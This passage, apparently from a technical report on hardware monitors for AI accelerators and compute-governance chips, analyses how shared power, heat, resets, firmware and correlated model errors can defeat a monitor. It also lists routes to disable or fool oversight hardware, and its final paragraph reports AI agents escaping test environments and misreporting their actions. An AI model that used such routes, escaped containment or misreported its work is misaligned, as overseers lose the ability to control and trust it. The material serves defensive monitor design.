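The usual protection is to run the chip at a higher voltage than it normally needs. Because power rises with the square of the voltage, Jiang and colleagues estimate that a 10% margin uses about 20% more power. That is 140 watts for a 700-watt accelerator but only 0.2 watts for a 1-watt monitor. A monitor with its own rail can have a generous margin for very little extra power, while one on the accelerator's rail gets whatever margin the accelerator's designers could fit within its power budget.

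### Who controls voltage and frequency

One power controller may manage both sides even if they have separate rails. In servers, this controller is usually a small processor on the chip, typically with one core and less than a megabyte of memory, according to Benini (2026) in *Energy efficiency and power management techniques for AI accelerators*. It sets voltages and frequencies based on sensor readings, requests from the operating system, hints from applications, and power limits from the board's management controller, a separate chip for remote administration. The open-source version that Benini presents adjusts frequencies 2,000 times a second and voltages 8,000 times a second.

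If this controller also manages the monitor, anyone who can command it may be able to slow the monitor or lower its voltage until it makes mistakes. The survey *Physical and Software Based Fault Injection Attacks Against TEEs in Mobile Devices* (2024) describes attacks that corrupted isolated computations through voltage or frequency controls that untrusted software could also reach. The controller should therefore accept changes to the monitor's settings only from the monitor or trusted boot code, even if it accepts requests about the accelerator from anyone.

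The power chips outside the processor need the same restriction. In TI's design, the power chip that feeds the island also feeds the application cores, and software uses it after boot to lower the cores' voltage from 0.8 volts to between 0.68 and 0.72. The Linux kernel documentation describes a driver for this family of power chips, and one of its commands turns off every voltage domain. If the main cores can reach the power chip's control bus, their operating system can turn off its own monitor. This command also stops the model, but one that changed only the island's voltage would be more dangerous because the model would keep running.

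If AI inference and its monitor share a power limit, the power controller could slow the monitor to stay within it, as the Jetson Orin Nano slowed its GPU. This could happen even though slowing the monitor would save only a few watts. Reserving a fixed amount of power for the monitor avoids the problem.

The controller may also react too slowly to keep the accelerator within its limit. Jain, Morris and colleagues (2026), in *PACER*, measured AMD's MI300X, a data-centre GPU rated at 750 watts, whose power manager makes a decision every 1 to 2 milliseconds. Language models switch between light and heavy work within microseconds, so the manager may raise the clock during a light phase just before a heavy one begins. Power peaked at 1.7 times the rating, or about 1,275 watts. Around 80% of the peaks in machine-learning workloads stayed below 1.2 times the rating, and fewer than 1% reached the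 maximum. These power figures are averages over 1 millisecond, so shorter peaks may have been higher.

An Open Compute Project specification lets an accelerator draw 1.7 times its rating for up to 2 milliseconds and twice its rating for up to 20 microseconds. Longer peaks can trigger the regulator's protection, and a monitor supplied by the same regulator could lose power along with the accelerator.

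A monitor can't rely on ordinary software readings to anticipate these peaks. NVIDIA's management library updates its power reading only about every 25 milliseconds, according to Jiang and colleagues. *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026) warns that such tools under-report peaks and make them hard to link to particular phases of the workload.

### Heat

Heat passes between the two sides even when they have separate regulators, because silicon conducts heat well and a metal heat spreader usually covers the whole chip. In *ThermE*, Lu, Wang and Liu (2026) heated one part of a Jetson AGX Orin at a time and measured the others. With only the GPU under load, the CPU warmed by 0.86 degrees for each degree the GPU warmed, so a GPU that heats up by 40 degrees would heat the CPU by about 34. In the other direction, the GPU warmed by 0.72 degrees for each degree the CPU warmed.

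*Thermal Modeling and Optimal Allocation of Avionics Safety-critical Tasks on Heterogeneous MPSoCs* (2025) likewise reports that temperatures near two groups of CPU cores on an NXP i.MX8 changed similarly over time. Placing the monitor in a far corner of the die may therefore delay the heat but not block it.

Lu and colleagues also ran a language model for 150 minutes on the Orin in a chamber at 48°C. After 22 minutes, at 98.56°C, the board reduced the GPU's clock speed by 6.7%. A minute and a half later it reduced the CPU's clock speed by 3.5%, and further reductions followed. Between 45 and 150 minutes, the model took 2.43 times as long to produce its first token. The clock speeds returned to normal only after a restart.

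Heat from the model would have slowed a monitor on those CPU cores. According to Lu and colleagues, throttling on such boards can halve the clock speed, which would double a 5-millisecond evaluation to 10 milliseconds. If the temperature keeps rising, the whole device shuts down, including the monitor. The researchers didn't measure Orin's safety island, but it sits under the same heat spreader.

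ThermE predicts the temperature with an average error of about 2 degrees and reduces the load before the hardware has to intervene. This helps performance, but ThermE can't protect a monitor from the software that runs the model, because it is part of that software. The more dependable solution is to build the monitor for higher temperatures than the accelerator and give it its own temperature sensor. If the accelerator has to stop at 100°C and the monitor works up to 125°C, the monitor has time to confirm that the chip is cooling down.

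### Reset and boot

If the main domain can reset the monitor, it can also hold the monitor in reset while the model runs. TI's design gives each side a separate reset line from the first power chip. According to Texas Instruments (2022), when a main supply fails, the power chip resets the main domain and turns off its supplies but keeps the island's on, whereas everything shuts down when one of the island's supplies fails. This makes sense because the island can supervise a main domain that is off, but the main domain shouldn't run without its monitor.

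A chip can respond to some errors without cutting the power. When the main domain of a TI AM65 chip signals an error, the power chip pulls the main reset line low for 200 microseconds but leaves the supplies on, according to Texas Instruments (2023). The island can then monitor the main domain as it restarts.

A reset can also erase a monitor's memory. If governance logic counts operations per day in ordinary memory, an owner can stay under the limit by resetting it every hour. To prevent this, the count has to be stored in permanent memory, or a reset has to take away permission, as it does in Petrie's off-switch.

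The monitor also has to be running before the model can start. In the power-up sequence that Texas Instruments gives for a chip with isolated domains, the 3.3-volt supplies come on first, followed by the 1.8-volt supplies after 2 milliseconds, the cores after 3 and the memory arrays after 4. At 13 milliseconds, when the crystal is stable, both sides leave reset together, so the boot software has to make sure that the monitor starts first. The chip also reads its boot settings from pins as it leaves reset, so someone who controls the board may be able to change how it boots.

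The software that loads a monitor's firmware controls the monitor, as with Orin's bootloader. On Arm's Mali GPUs, the main operating system's kernel driver loads the firmware for the GPU's small management processor. *FAARM* (2025) treats this driver as untrusted and notes that none of the defences it surveyed checks that firmware cryptographically or prevents a return to an older version. A signature alone doesn't stop an attacker from installing an old, genuine version with a known flaw. A check is also useless if someone can replace the firmware after it is checked but before it starts running.

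It is safer to start the monitor first. The monitor boots from code permanently built into the chip, copies its firmware into private memory, and checks the firmware's signature and version there. It then sets and locks the limits on voltage, frequency and memory access before releasing the accelerator from reset. If the accelerator also needs a continuous "run" signal from the monitor, resetting the monitor stops the model.

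### Locking the limits

Hardware locks can stop the operating system from changing these settings. *Terracotta* (2026), a design for a programmable memory controller, lets only early boot software write to its configuration tables. Lock bits then block changes until the next reset, even from a malicious operating system. The same method could also lock a minimum voltage and maximum frequency for the monitor. Because a reset removes the lock, this protects the limits only if the trusted boot code always runs first afterward.

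A locked register doesn't help if another part of the chip can bypass it. *Sockeye* (2025) presents a tool that searches for such bypasses using models based on chips' reference manuals. On the Pico 2, a small microcontroller, the tool found that a core outside the secure area could set the security level of a DMA engine, which could then bypass the isolation. It found a similar problem in the ASPEED AST 2600, which many servers use as a board management controller. That chip also runs power-management firmware, so a weakness there could affect the AI chip's power supply.

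### Detecting droops and glitches

A droop detector measures the supply voltage, either directly or by timing a test circuit that slows down as the voltage falls. When the voltage drops, it reduces the load or the clock frequency. *Experimental Verification of Fast Voltage Droop Correction Circuits* (Srinivas, Jones and colleagues, 2026) describes tests of a detector on a chip made with an older 130-nanometre process. The detector responds within about two clock cycles by slowing the clock, in the tests from about 83 to 66 MHz. Srinivas and colleagues assume that the droop doesn't affect the detector itself, and suggest giving it separate power pins or an entirely separate supply. A monitor needs the same protection if it has to report a droop that is disturbing the rest of the chip.

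IBM's Telum II, a server processor, slows its instruction rate when its sensors detect a droop, which halves the droop, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *IBM’s Tellum II Voltage Guard Band Reduction*. Telum II's on-chip regulators also give its cache memory a separate supply. Tien and Frank (2026), in *Proactive power management based supply regulation with online learning*, report a 59% reduction in the worst droop on a test chip that uses a small neural network to control its regulator. Jiang and colleagues reduced the worst droop by 20% in software by staggering the start times of groups of GPU threads, without reducing throughput.

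Limiting the accelerator's power can also protect a shared supply. Jain and colleagues added a circuit that estimates power from activity counters in less than a microsecond and slows the clock when the estimate exceeds a threshold. Fewer than 2% of measured power readings exceeded the limit. Limiting one language model to 750 watts delayed its first token by 26%, but a threshold of 1.2 to 1.3 times the rating removed the highest peaks and slowed it very little. Because the threshold is configurable, it also needs a lock.

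Glitch detectors are designed to catch deliberate disturbances. Intel introduced one with its 12th-generation Core processors to detect electromagnetic interference and tampering with the voltage and clock pins. It measures delays in a test circuit and signals an error when they exceed what normal operation could cause. If the setting is too sensitive, ordinary voltage droops cause false alarms, so Intel developed a calibration procedure that tests for both false alarms and missed glitches.

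Intel placed this detector in a companion chip separate from the main processor. A detector on a large accelerator's die would have to tolerate much deeper normal droops, so it could miss a deliberate glitch of the same size. False alarms can also disrupt legitimate use. Petrie suggests that a glitch detector in each security block could reset the block's usage allowance to zero. In that design, a detector that reacted to ordinary droops would repeatedly lock a legitimate owner's chip.

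A separate supply reduces this conflict because less of the accelerator's noise reaches the detector. In TI's design, the power chips check each of the island's main supplies for voltages too high or too low. For systems that have to meet ASIL D, Texas Instruments (2022) adds current monitoring and protection against excess input voltage. On larger TI processors, according to Texas Instruments, a separate high-current regulator powers the application cores, so the largest current steps stay out of the power chip that feeds the island.

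With separate regulators, the monitor can also stop the model by signaling the power chip to turn off the accelerator's supply while the monitor's own supply stays on. This works even if the accelerator has jammed the interconnect or doesn't respond to its reset line. The signal needs its own wire or a control bus that the main cores can't block.

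## Estimating the chance that both sides fail together

Shared power, clocks, heat and memory make it more likely that an accelerator and its monitor will fail together. Safety engineers often combine these causes into one number, β (beta), the fraction of failures that hit both sides at once. This works reasonably well for random hardware faults, much less well for design errors, and not at all for attacks.

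### The beta-factor model

Suppose a system has two channels, and either one can prevent an accident alone. Each has a constant failure rate λ, so its chance of failing within a short time T is about λT. If a fraction β of these failures hits both channels, the chance that both have failed by time T is about

((1 − β)λT)² + βλT

The first term is the chance of two separate failures, and the second is the chance of one shared failure. If λT is 0.001, a single channel fails in 1,000 of every million cases. The table shows how much a second channel reduces that number.

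| β | Separate failures, per million | Shared failures, per million | Total, per million | Improvement over one channel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1,000 times |
| 0.1% | 1 | 1 | 2 | 500 times |
| 2% | 0.96 | 20 | 21 | 48 times |
| 25% | 0.56 | 250 | about 250 | 4 times |

The shared term soon dominates because a shared failure takes only one rare event, while separate failures take two. Making each channel ten times more reliable cuts the separate-failure term a hundredfold but the shared term only tenfold. As a rule of thumb, the shared term is larger whenever β exceeds λT, which is 0.1% here. Adding a third channel would barely help. At a β of 2%, it would prevent almost all the separate failures, which occur in about 1 case in a million, but not the shared failures, which occur in about 20 in a million.

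Part 6 of IEC 61508 has a fuller formula that includes repair times and failures that diagnostics detect. Analog Devices' *When Two Isn't Better Than One* simplifies it by ignoring repair times and assuming that nobody tests the channels during a 20-year life. Multiplying the simplified failure rate by T gives the formula above. At a β of 2%, the shared term dominates once each channel has fewer than about 100 dangerous undetected failures per billion hours. At 10%, that threshold rises to about 620. Regular testing reduces the first term because it can find a failed channel before the other fails, but it doesn't affect the shared term.

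An accelerator and its monitor don't fit the formula exactly. If the accelerator fails first, the monitor stops it, and a later fault in the monitor does no harm. The combination is dangerous only if the monitor fails first, which halves the first term when the two failure rates are equal. Some shared failures are also harmless when stopping the model is safe. For example, losing the power supply stops both the monitor and the model. The dangerous ones leave the model running, such as a voltage dip that hangs the monitor and corrupts the accelerator's results.

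The two failure rates may also be very different. Suppose the accelerator has a 1 in 100 chance of failing dangerously over some period and the monitor has a 1 in 10,000 chance. A β of 2% adds 2 shared failures per million if it is a fraction of the monitor's failures, but 200 per million if it is a fraction of the accelerator's. The second figure is impossible, because the monitor fails in only 100 cases per million. Anyone who quotes β for such a pair therefore has to specify which side's failures it is a fraction of.

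### What IEC 61508 asks of one chip

According to Analog Devices, the machinery standard ISO 13849-1 assumes a β of 2%. Two channels on one chip share more than two separate devices do, so Annex E of IEC 61508-2 sets special requirements for them. The annex grew out of a German proposal backed by IFA, an occupational safety institute. IFA's *Safety microcontrollers growing in popularity* (2012) explains that each channel needs its own physical block, at a minimum distance from the other. Designers also have to prevent the power supply from disturbing both channels, for example by giving each its own. Each channel needs diagnostics that detect at least 60% of dangerous failures and respond if a defect heats the chip.

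*Functional Safety for Integrated Circuits Used in Variable Speed Drives* (Meany, 2016) gives the minimum distance between blocks as ten times the minimum design rule, the smallest dimension the manufacturing process allows. If that dimension were 50 nanometres, the blocks would need to be only half a micrometre apart. This may prevent a short circuit between them, but it doesn't stop heat from passing from one to the other.

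Meany also notes that the annex covers only digital circuits and so excludes analogue parts such as temperature sensors. The annex defines on-chip redundancy as duplicating or triplicating a functional unit, and Meany says this restriction is widely ignored when other standards cite the annex. Meany believes the annex was written with dual-core microcontrollers in mind, possibly in lockstep, and that its rules may be excessive for a block that only checks a different block. A safety island that supervises an accelerator is closer to the second case.

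The annex gives on-chip redundancy its own β, called βIC. An engineer starts from a base value, raises it for features that couple the channels, and lowers it for measures that separate them. The final value cannot exceed 0.25. According to Kanekawa (2013), in *Potential of Fault-Detection Coverage by means of On-Chip Redundancy*, this ceiling is meant to keep a safety function within the SIL 3 limit of 100 dangerous failures per billion hours. Kanekawa argues that a higher β is acceptable if the failure rate is below 400 per billion hours, which is consistent with the ceiling because a quarter of 400 is 100. But the limit applies to the whole safety function, and Meany suggests that one chip may be allowed only 1 of those 100 failures. At a β of 0.25, each channel's rate would then have to be below 4 per billion hours.

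Annex E rules out SIL 4 for a single chip because, as quoted in Microchip's *System Design Approach*, engineers can't yet identify and counter every effect with enough confidence. Cai, Jin and colleagues (2014) analyzed a programmable chip in *Analysis on the application of on-chip redundancy in the safety-critical system* and also concluded that SIL 3 is the maximum. Kanekawa disagrees, and calculates that a chip could meet the SIL 4 failure limit if redundant codes detected enough of the shared failures.

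A method for nuclear control systems shows how much β can depend on an assessor's judgement. *Quantitative Evaluation of Common Cause Failures in High Safety-significant Safety-related Digital Instrumentation* (2022) presents a scoring table that originated with Humphreys. The assessor grades a system from A (worst) to E in eight categories, adds up the points and divides by 51,000. Eight As give a β of 0.3, eight Cs give 0.017, and eight Es give 0.001. Changing the most heavily weighted category from C to A, with the other seven still at C, would raise β to 0.073 and more than quadruple the estimated number of shared failures.

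Perez, Gonzalez and colleagues write in *A safety concept for a wind power mixed-criticality embedded system* that off-the-shelf processors rarely meet Annex E. They planned to move a wind turbine's controls and safety functions from two processors to one multicore chip. Without Annex E, they couldn't claim that the chip would tolerate a hardware fault, so to reach SIL 2, at least 90% of its failures would have to be safe or detected, instead of 60%. Some chips do meet the annex. Xilinx said in an announcement carried by EEJournal that its Zynq-7000 had passed an Annex E assessment for a single-chip SIL 3 design, carried out by the certification company TÜV Rheinland.

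### Analysing shared causes one by one

ISO 26262 relies less on a single number to establish the independence that split requirements need. Designers can, for example, split an ASIL D requirement into two ASIL B requirements, or keep ASIL D for the monitor and assign no ASIL to the model. The second option suits a large neural network, which is hard to certify, but it makes safety depend entirely on the monitor.

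To justify either split, designers carry out a dependent failure analysis. They list everything the two elements share, work out how each item could make both fail, and choose countermeasures. A short analysis of an accelerator and its safety island might look like this:

| Shared item | Failure | Effect | Countermeasure | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power input | Voltage dips | Both sides miscalculate | Separate regulators and a voltage detector that stops the accelerator | Losing the input stops both sides |
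| Crystal | Runs slow | The monitor's deadlines get longer | A second oscillator and a clock comparator | Errors within the comparator's tolerance |
| Voltage reference | Drifts | Both temperature sensors read too low | A separate reference for each side | Both references may age in the same way |
| Main memory | Traffic delays reads | The monitor sees faults too late | Private memory and a time limit on each read | The monitor may stop a healthy accelerator |
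| Boot firmware | A bug leaves a firewall open | The model's software can overwrite the monitor | A separate check of the settings before the accelerator starts | A bug in the check itself |

A shared voltage reference is an easily overlooked way for both sides to fail together. A temperature sensor often works by comparing a voltage that varies with temperature against a fixed reference voltage. If both sides share this reference and it drifts, both sensors might read 10°C too low. An accelerator at 105°C would then appear to be at 95°C, below a limit of 100°C, and comparing the two sensors wouldn't reveal the error.

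Two references could still drift together, because the plastic package puts stress on the chip as it heats and cools. Hoovinalli, in *'Mind The Gap' Between Redundant Hardware Elements for Functional Safety*, explains that this stress is greatest at the centre of the die. Placing the references where the stress differs makes them drift by different amounts, so a comparison can detect the drift. Hoovinalli also recommends surrounding each element with guard rings and keeping the elements' wiring from overlapping. For critical functions, such as monitoring a car battery's temperature, Hoovinalli advises using two different designs instead of two copies of one.

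This kind of analysis shows designers what to change, which β alone doesn't. However, it covers only the shared items that someone listed, and it doesn't give the probability of what remains.

### Failures without a rate

The beta-factor model assumes that failures occur at random and at a steady average rate, but failures caused by a design error don't follow this pattern. Suppose the accelerator's driver and the monitor both use a library that counts milliseconds in a 32-bit number. The count returns to zero after 49.7 days, and if the library handles this badly, both programs fail at that moment on every chip that has been running that long. Before then, the error has no effect. A β based on years of hardware failures wouldn't predict this.

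Analog Devices notes that engineers generally consider the contribution of such errors impossible to quantify. IEC 61508 instead deals with them through the development process. According to Analog Devices' *Functional Safety for Integrated Circuits*, Annex F of part 2 lists chip design measures and marks each as recommended or highly recommended. These measures make errors less likely, but they don't show how often two designs will share an error.

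The model fits attacks even less well. If one key signs the firmware for both sides, someone who steals it can replace both programs on the same day. Designers can reduce this risk by using separate keys and having different people control them.

### Programs that failed together

Using different software on each side may help avoid shared design errors. In N-version programming, separate teams write their own versions of the same program, and a voter selects the majority output. Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether such versions fail independently. Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine wrote 27 versions of a program that decides whether radar reflections come from a threatening missile. They all worked from one carefully revised specification, and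 the researchers told them not to discuss the project with each other.

Each version had to pass its own set of 200 acceptance tests, so that the tests wouldn't filter out the same errors from all of them. Knight and Leveson then ran every version on a million random inputs and compared its 241 results per input with those of a thoroughly tested reference program. The versions were very reliable. Six never failed, and the average failure rate was 0.07%.

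Two or more versions failed together on 1,255 inputs. Based on the individual failure rates, this would have happened on only about 126 inputs if the failures had been independent. Eight versions failed together on two inputs. One version from Virginia failed on 323 inputs, and one version from California failed on all of those inputs too. If their failures had been independent, the two would probably never have failed together.

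Some programmers had made the same mistakes. Four versions compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, so rounding errors gave wrong answers in borderline cases. Several others checked whether three points lay on a straight line but did not account for the angle between them being 180 degrees as well as zero. About half of the 45 faults involved two or more programs. Knight and Leveson later found that different mistakes can also cause failures on the same input, because some inputs are harder to process correctly.

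Algirdas Avizienis, a leading advocate of N-version programming, and several of his former students criticised the experiment. They blamed the results on casual development, inexperienced programmers and inadequate testing, and pointed to their own experiment at UCLA, which found few identical faults. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that the UCLA researchers had counted faults but hadn't tested whether failures were independent. They also cited a NASA experiment with 20 programs from four universities, which too found that failures weren't independent. Its development method was close to UCLA's, and one of the critics took part.

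The NASA experiment is the strongest reply, since its method was closer to the one the critics preferred. But both experiments used fairly small programs, and Knight and Leveson limited their conclusion to the problem they had tested. Groups of three of their programs failed in about 40 cases per million, compared with 700 for a single program. If the programs had failed independently, the groups would have failed in about 1 case per million. Different software for the monitor is therefore worth having, but multiplying the two failure rates greatly exaggerates the benefit.

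Testing cannot establish independence when the required failure rate is extremely low, as Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*. If the requirement is one joint failure per billion hours, a single test system that just meets it would run for about 114,000 years on average before both programs failed together.

The question has become more practical now that language models can write many versions of a program cheaply. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that people are experimenting with this. But if one model writes all the versions, it may misread the specification in the same way each time.

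### When the monitor is a neural network

A neural network that checks another one may have learned the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 language models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Random choice among the three wrong options would have given 33%. For 349 models on a second set of 12,032 questions, most with ten options, the figure was 42%, against 13% for random choice.

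Suppose a monitor answers each question itself and raises an alarm when its answer differs from the model's. If both are wrong on 100 questions, they give the same wrong answer on about 60, so those errors pass without an alarm. If they picked their wrong answers at random, 33 would be expected to pass.

Models from the same company agreed more often on wrong answers, as did models with the same architecture. On the second set, each shared trait raised agreement by about 7 percentage points, so buying the monitor from another company would remove only a small part of the overlap. More accurate models also made more similar errors, even when their companies and architectures differed. A more accurate monitor may therefore be more likely to repeat the model's remaining mistakes.

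Kim and colleagues also had some models grade others by comparing the others' answers with their own. The graders overestimated the accuracy of weaker models because they marked shared mistakes as correct, and underestimated the accuracy of stronger models because they rejected correct answers that differed from their own. A monitor that worked this way would miss errors and also stop correct outputs.

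*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found similar overlap. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. For 98.4% of questions, at least one of the models was right. A monitor that takes a majority vote among several models may therefore do worse than one that uses only the best model.

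*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. Part of this correlation arises because a surprising event makes every sensible forecaster wrong in the same direction, even if they share no flaw. But surprises affect human forecasters too, and their errors typically have a correlation of only 0.1 to 0.3.

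None of these tests measures how often a monitor misses harmful outputs. Designers can measure that directly by collecting harmful outputs from the model and counting how many the monitor misses. If 1% of the model's outputs are harmful and the monitor misses 5% of harmful outputs in a general test, multiplying the two gives an estimate of 0.05% getting through. But if the monitor misses 40% of this model's harmful outputs, the true figure is 0.4%, eight times as high. A monitor that uses different information from the model, such as the lidar that Nesti and colleagues used to check a camera-based network, is less likely to repeat the model's mistakes.

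### Standards for supervising AI

ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 technical report on functional safety and AI, describes several ways to supervise an AI element. A supervision function can keep the system's behaviour within fixed safe limits, or a detector can switch to a conventional backup, as in Simplex. The report also discusses using several different AI models together, where correlated errors become a problem. It offers only guidance, but its successor, the ISO/IEC TS 22440 series, is intended to add requirements. For cars, ISO/PAS 8800 also covers architectural measures such as redundancy and monitoring.

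TR 5469 also classifies AI by its role in safety. Its level D is for AI that isn't part of a safety function and can't affect one, because designers have separated it sufficiently and controlled its behaviour. A model on an accelerator would qualify only if its designers could show that it can't interfere with the safety function through any part they share.

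## Moving the monitor to another die or another chip

A monitor on its own die doesn't share silicon with the inference compute, and one in its own package also avoids most of the shared heat. But its information has to cross connections between dies or chips. These carry less data than wires on a single die and give the chip's owner more places to interfere.

### Stacking a safety die on the AI chip

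Chip makers can place two dies side by side on an interposer, a thin piece of silicon whose wires connect them, or bond one die on top of the other. In a stack, signals and power pass through a die along vertical metal columns called through-silicon vias.

*3D Guard-Layer* (Kurshan, Xie and Franzon, 2025) proposes both arrangements for AI chips in devices such as cars and drones. These devices often rely on a distant data centre for security checks, which stop when the network fails or comes under attack. The guard layer, a second die with its own processors, would run the checks inside the device.

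Sensors in the AI die would measure the activity, power, noise and temperature of individual blocks. The layouts of the two dies would line up, so each group of sensors would connect directly to the part of the guard layer that analyses its readings. If separate parts of the AI chip process images and sound, instructions hidden in an image might cause unusual activity in the image part. A flood of network requests might produce extra heat. This evidence is indirect, since a crowded street could also make the image part busier. Kurshan and colleagues give no figures for missed attacks or false alarms.

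The guard layer would also run shadow models, separate AI models that check the main one. Some would use different sensors from the main model, so a fake signal sent to one sensor wouldn't necessarily fool both models. If the main model appeared compromised, the guard layer would switch to a shadow model and keep the device working without a network. A small guard layer would only have room for a smaller model, so the device could probably do less after the switch. The shadow model might also repeat the main model's mistakes.

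The shadow models would learn new attack patterns, partly by exchanging information with systems in the cloud. This would keep the monitor up to date but also give attackers a network route to it. Someone who controlled the updates could train the guard layer to ignore a particular attack.

The main advantage of a stack over a separate chip is that the monitor can receive more data. Kurshan and colleagues consider 10,000 to 100,000 vias. If each carried a billion bits a second, 10,000 would carry 1.25 terabytes a second, about ten times as much as an H100's PCIe connection. Some vias would have to carry power instead, but the monitor's speed would probably limit the data rate before the vias did.

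Three of the four arrangements that Kurshan and colleagues consider take no space on the AI die for vias. In the fourth, the guard layer sits on top and its vias pass through the AI die. They estimate the vias would take up between almost nothing and 0.47% of the chip's area. The highest figure is for 100,000 vias, each 3 micrometres across, on a 150 mm² chip. It appears to count only the area of the vias, about 0.7 mm². At the assumed spacing of 10 micrometres, the whole grid would cover 10 mm², or 6.7% of the chip, though designers could use some of the space between the vias.

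A guard layer would raise manufacturing costs by an estimated 3.75% for mid-range and expensive systems and by almost 60% for the cheapest. As a rough guide for data-centre hardware, *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* suggests that an extra 1 to 2% might be a significant burden in ordinary use, or 5% if regulations required the monitor. By that measure, a guard layer would be affordable only on the more expensive chips, and probably only if the law required it.

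Kurshan and colleagues report no prototype or measurements, and they don't analyse the heat and power paths that the two dies share. A simple calculation shows why heat matters. Suppose the guard layer sits between the AI die and the heat sink, and 40 watts from the AI die pass through a bonding layer with an area of 400 mm². If the bonding layer is 20 micrometres thick and has a thermal conductivity of 1 watt per metre per degree, the temperature difference across it is

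(40 W / 0.0004 m²) × 0.00002 m / (1 W/m·°C) = 2°C

If the AI die ran at 95°C, the monitor would therefore be at about 93°C. If the guard layer were underneath, its heat would have to escape through the AI die, so it would be at least as hot as that die. Placing the dies side by side on an interposer would help, but they would normally still share a package and its cooling.

Power raises a similar problem because the current for the upper die usually passes through the lower one. Damage to an AI die at the bottom of the stack could therefore cut power to the monitor above it. Kurshan and colleagues expect the stack's vertical power grid to protect against deliberate voltage glitches, but this protection depends on giving the guard layer its own vias and regulator.

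A second die can also come from a different manufacturer, which makes it harder for someone to hide a malicious circuit in both. A malicious circuit in the AI die could still falsify the sensor readings, because the sensors are in that die.

### Where to put a guarantee processor

The same choice arises in the flexHEG proposals for data-centre chips. Petrie and Aarne consider putting the guarantee processor on the accelerator's main die, on a chiplet (a small die that shares a package with others), on a network card, or on a server control module (a plug-in board for managing the server).

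| Location | Resistance to tampering | Access to data | Ease of auditing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main die | High, because signals never leave the chip | The chip's internal state | Low, unless the processor is a separate open-source block |
| Chiplet | Fairly high, but connections between dies are more exposed | Data passing between the accelerator and its memory or network, depending on position | Higher, because inspectors can examine a small separate die |
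| Network card | Lower, because an owner can remove or bypass it | Network traffic, and possibly the accelerator's memory | Fairly high, because another company can supply a purpose-built card |
| Server control module | Lowest, because it is off the main data path and easier to deceive | Power use, and possibly the accelerator's memory | High, because an open design can replace the existing module |

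Putting the monitor on the main die also prevents anyone from diverting accelerators from the supply chain before the monitor goes in, because the same manufacturing step produces both. With plug-in monitors, inspectors would have to track each accelerator until a technician installed one.

Petrie and Aarne also suggest placing the guarantee processor in the accelerator's high-bandwidth memory, the stacks of DRAM that hold the model's weights. Memory makers are already trying to add processors to these stacks. A monitor there could record the contents of memory and recheck randomly chosen calculations. It would also be hard to avoid, because all leading accelerators use this memory and few companies can make it.

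The network card is the most promising place for a retrofit. Recent cards handle about 100 gigabytes a second and can encrypt the data that leaves a server. Amazon uses its own cards, called Nitro, as a security boundary between customers' virtual machines. But a card can inspect only the traffic that reaches it, and GPUs in the same server or rack usually exchange data over faster direct links. Large cloud companies also have their own network hardware and protocols, which would be expensive to replace.

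Any monitor outside the accelerator may have trouble reading the accelerator's memory. NVIDIA lets other devices read GPU memory directly, but its confidential computing mode, which protects customers' data from the server's operator, blocks such reads. A monitor that relied on them would need an exception, which an attacker might also use to steal the data.

A separate guarantee processor makes it easier to use several suppliers. Three processors from different manufacturers could run the same checks and vote on the result, so no single supplier could secretly disable the rules. If the chip instead stopped whenever the processors disagreed, one compromised processor could shut it down at any time.

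Moving the monitor away from the accelerator also means that a tamper-resistant enclosure has to cover more hardware, including the connection between them. A box around a whole server or rack is quicker to design than one around each chip, but repairs become a problem. If each of 72 accelerators has a 5% chance of failing in a year, the chance that at least one fails is

1 − 0.95⁷² = 97.5%

If an accelerator failed, the operator would have to open the enclosure, which weakens its protection, or install spares beforehand and leave the failed one inside. Cooling is also harder. An NVIDIA B200 produces up to 1,200 watts of heat, so 72 of them would produce up to about 86 kilowatts. The enclosure has to let that heat out without leaving a gap for an attacker's tools.

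Building the guarantee processor into the accelerator would take the longest. Petrie and Aarne roughly estimate 1 to 4 years to change all the leading designs. Based on an analysis by the research institute Epoch AI, they add 2.7 to 3.9 years for older accelerators to stop being useful for frontier AI development. The total is 3.7 to 7.9 years from when the manufacturer starts work. If work began in December 2026, integrated monitors would displace older hardware sometime between the summer of 2030 and the autumn of 2034. It would take longer if companies bought new chips more slowly than they do now.

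This is well after the proposal's target of large-scale deployment by 2027, which Petrie and Aarne chose because companies plan to build many large data centres between 2025 and 2030. An operator could add a network card or control module much sooner, but either would protect less well against a determined owner.

### How ready the governance designs are

Ansari rates the 20 mechanisms in his taxonomy on four levels. Currently deployable mechanisms have at least a functional prototype, and near-term ones need engineering but no fundamental research. Mechanisms that require R&D are plausible but have no working prototype, and speculative ones have no clear route to being built. He rates on-chip metering, flexHEG's verifiable reports and hardware off-switches as requiring R&D. The existing flexHEG prototype measures only power, so it doesn't show that the full design works.

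Ansari also calls the guarantee processor a single point of failure, and notes that nobody has published how much passing all of a chip's data through it reduces performance. Petrie and Aarne's estimates for encrypting this data cover only part of that reduction. They exclude, for example, any time the accelerator spends waiting for the processor to approve a transfer.

Ansari suggests starting with the performance counters already on today's chips for domestic regulation, where cloud companies are likely to cooperate, and using guarantee processors in enclosures for international agreements. He also argues that governance hardware doesn't need to be tamper-proof if inspectors can detect tampering, as with nuclear safeguards. This standard makes a separate chip more practical, because seals and cameras can protect a server more easily than the inside of a chip. But inspectors discover a broken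 seal only after the violation, so a rule that must never be broken still needs hardware that can stop the accelerator.

### NVIDIA Sentry

The taxonomy dates from April 2026. In September, NVIDIA announced a monitor on a separate chip, though for a different purpose. The monitor supervises AI agents (programs in which a model uses tools to carry out tasks) for the company that runs them. NVIDIA (2026) says it developed the system after several frontier labs reported that agents had escaped from their test environments and that some had misreported what they did.

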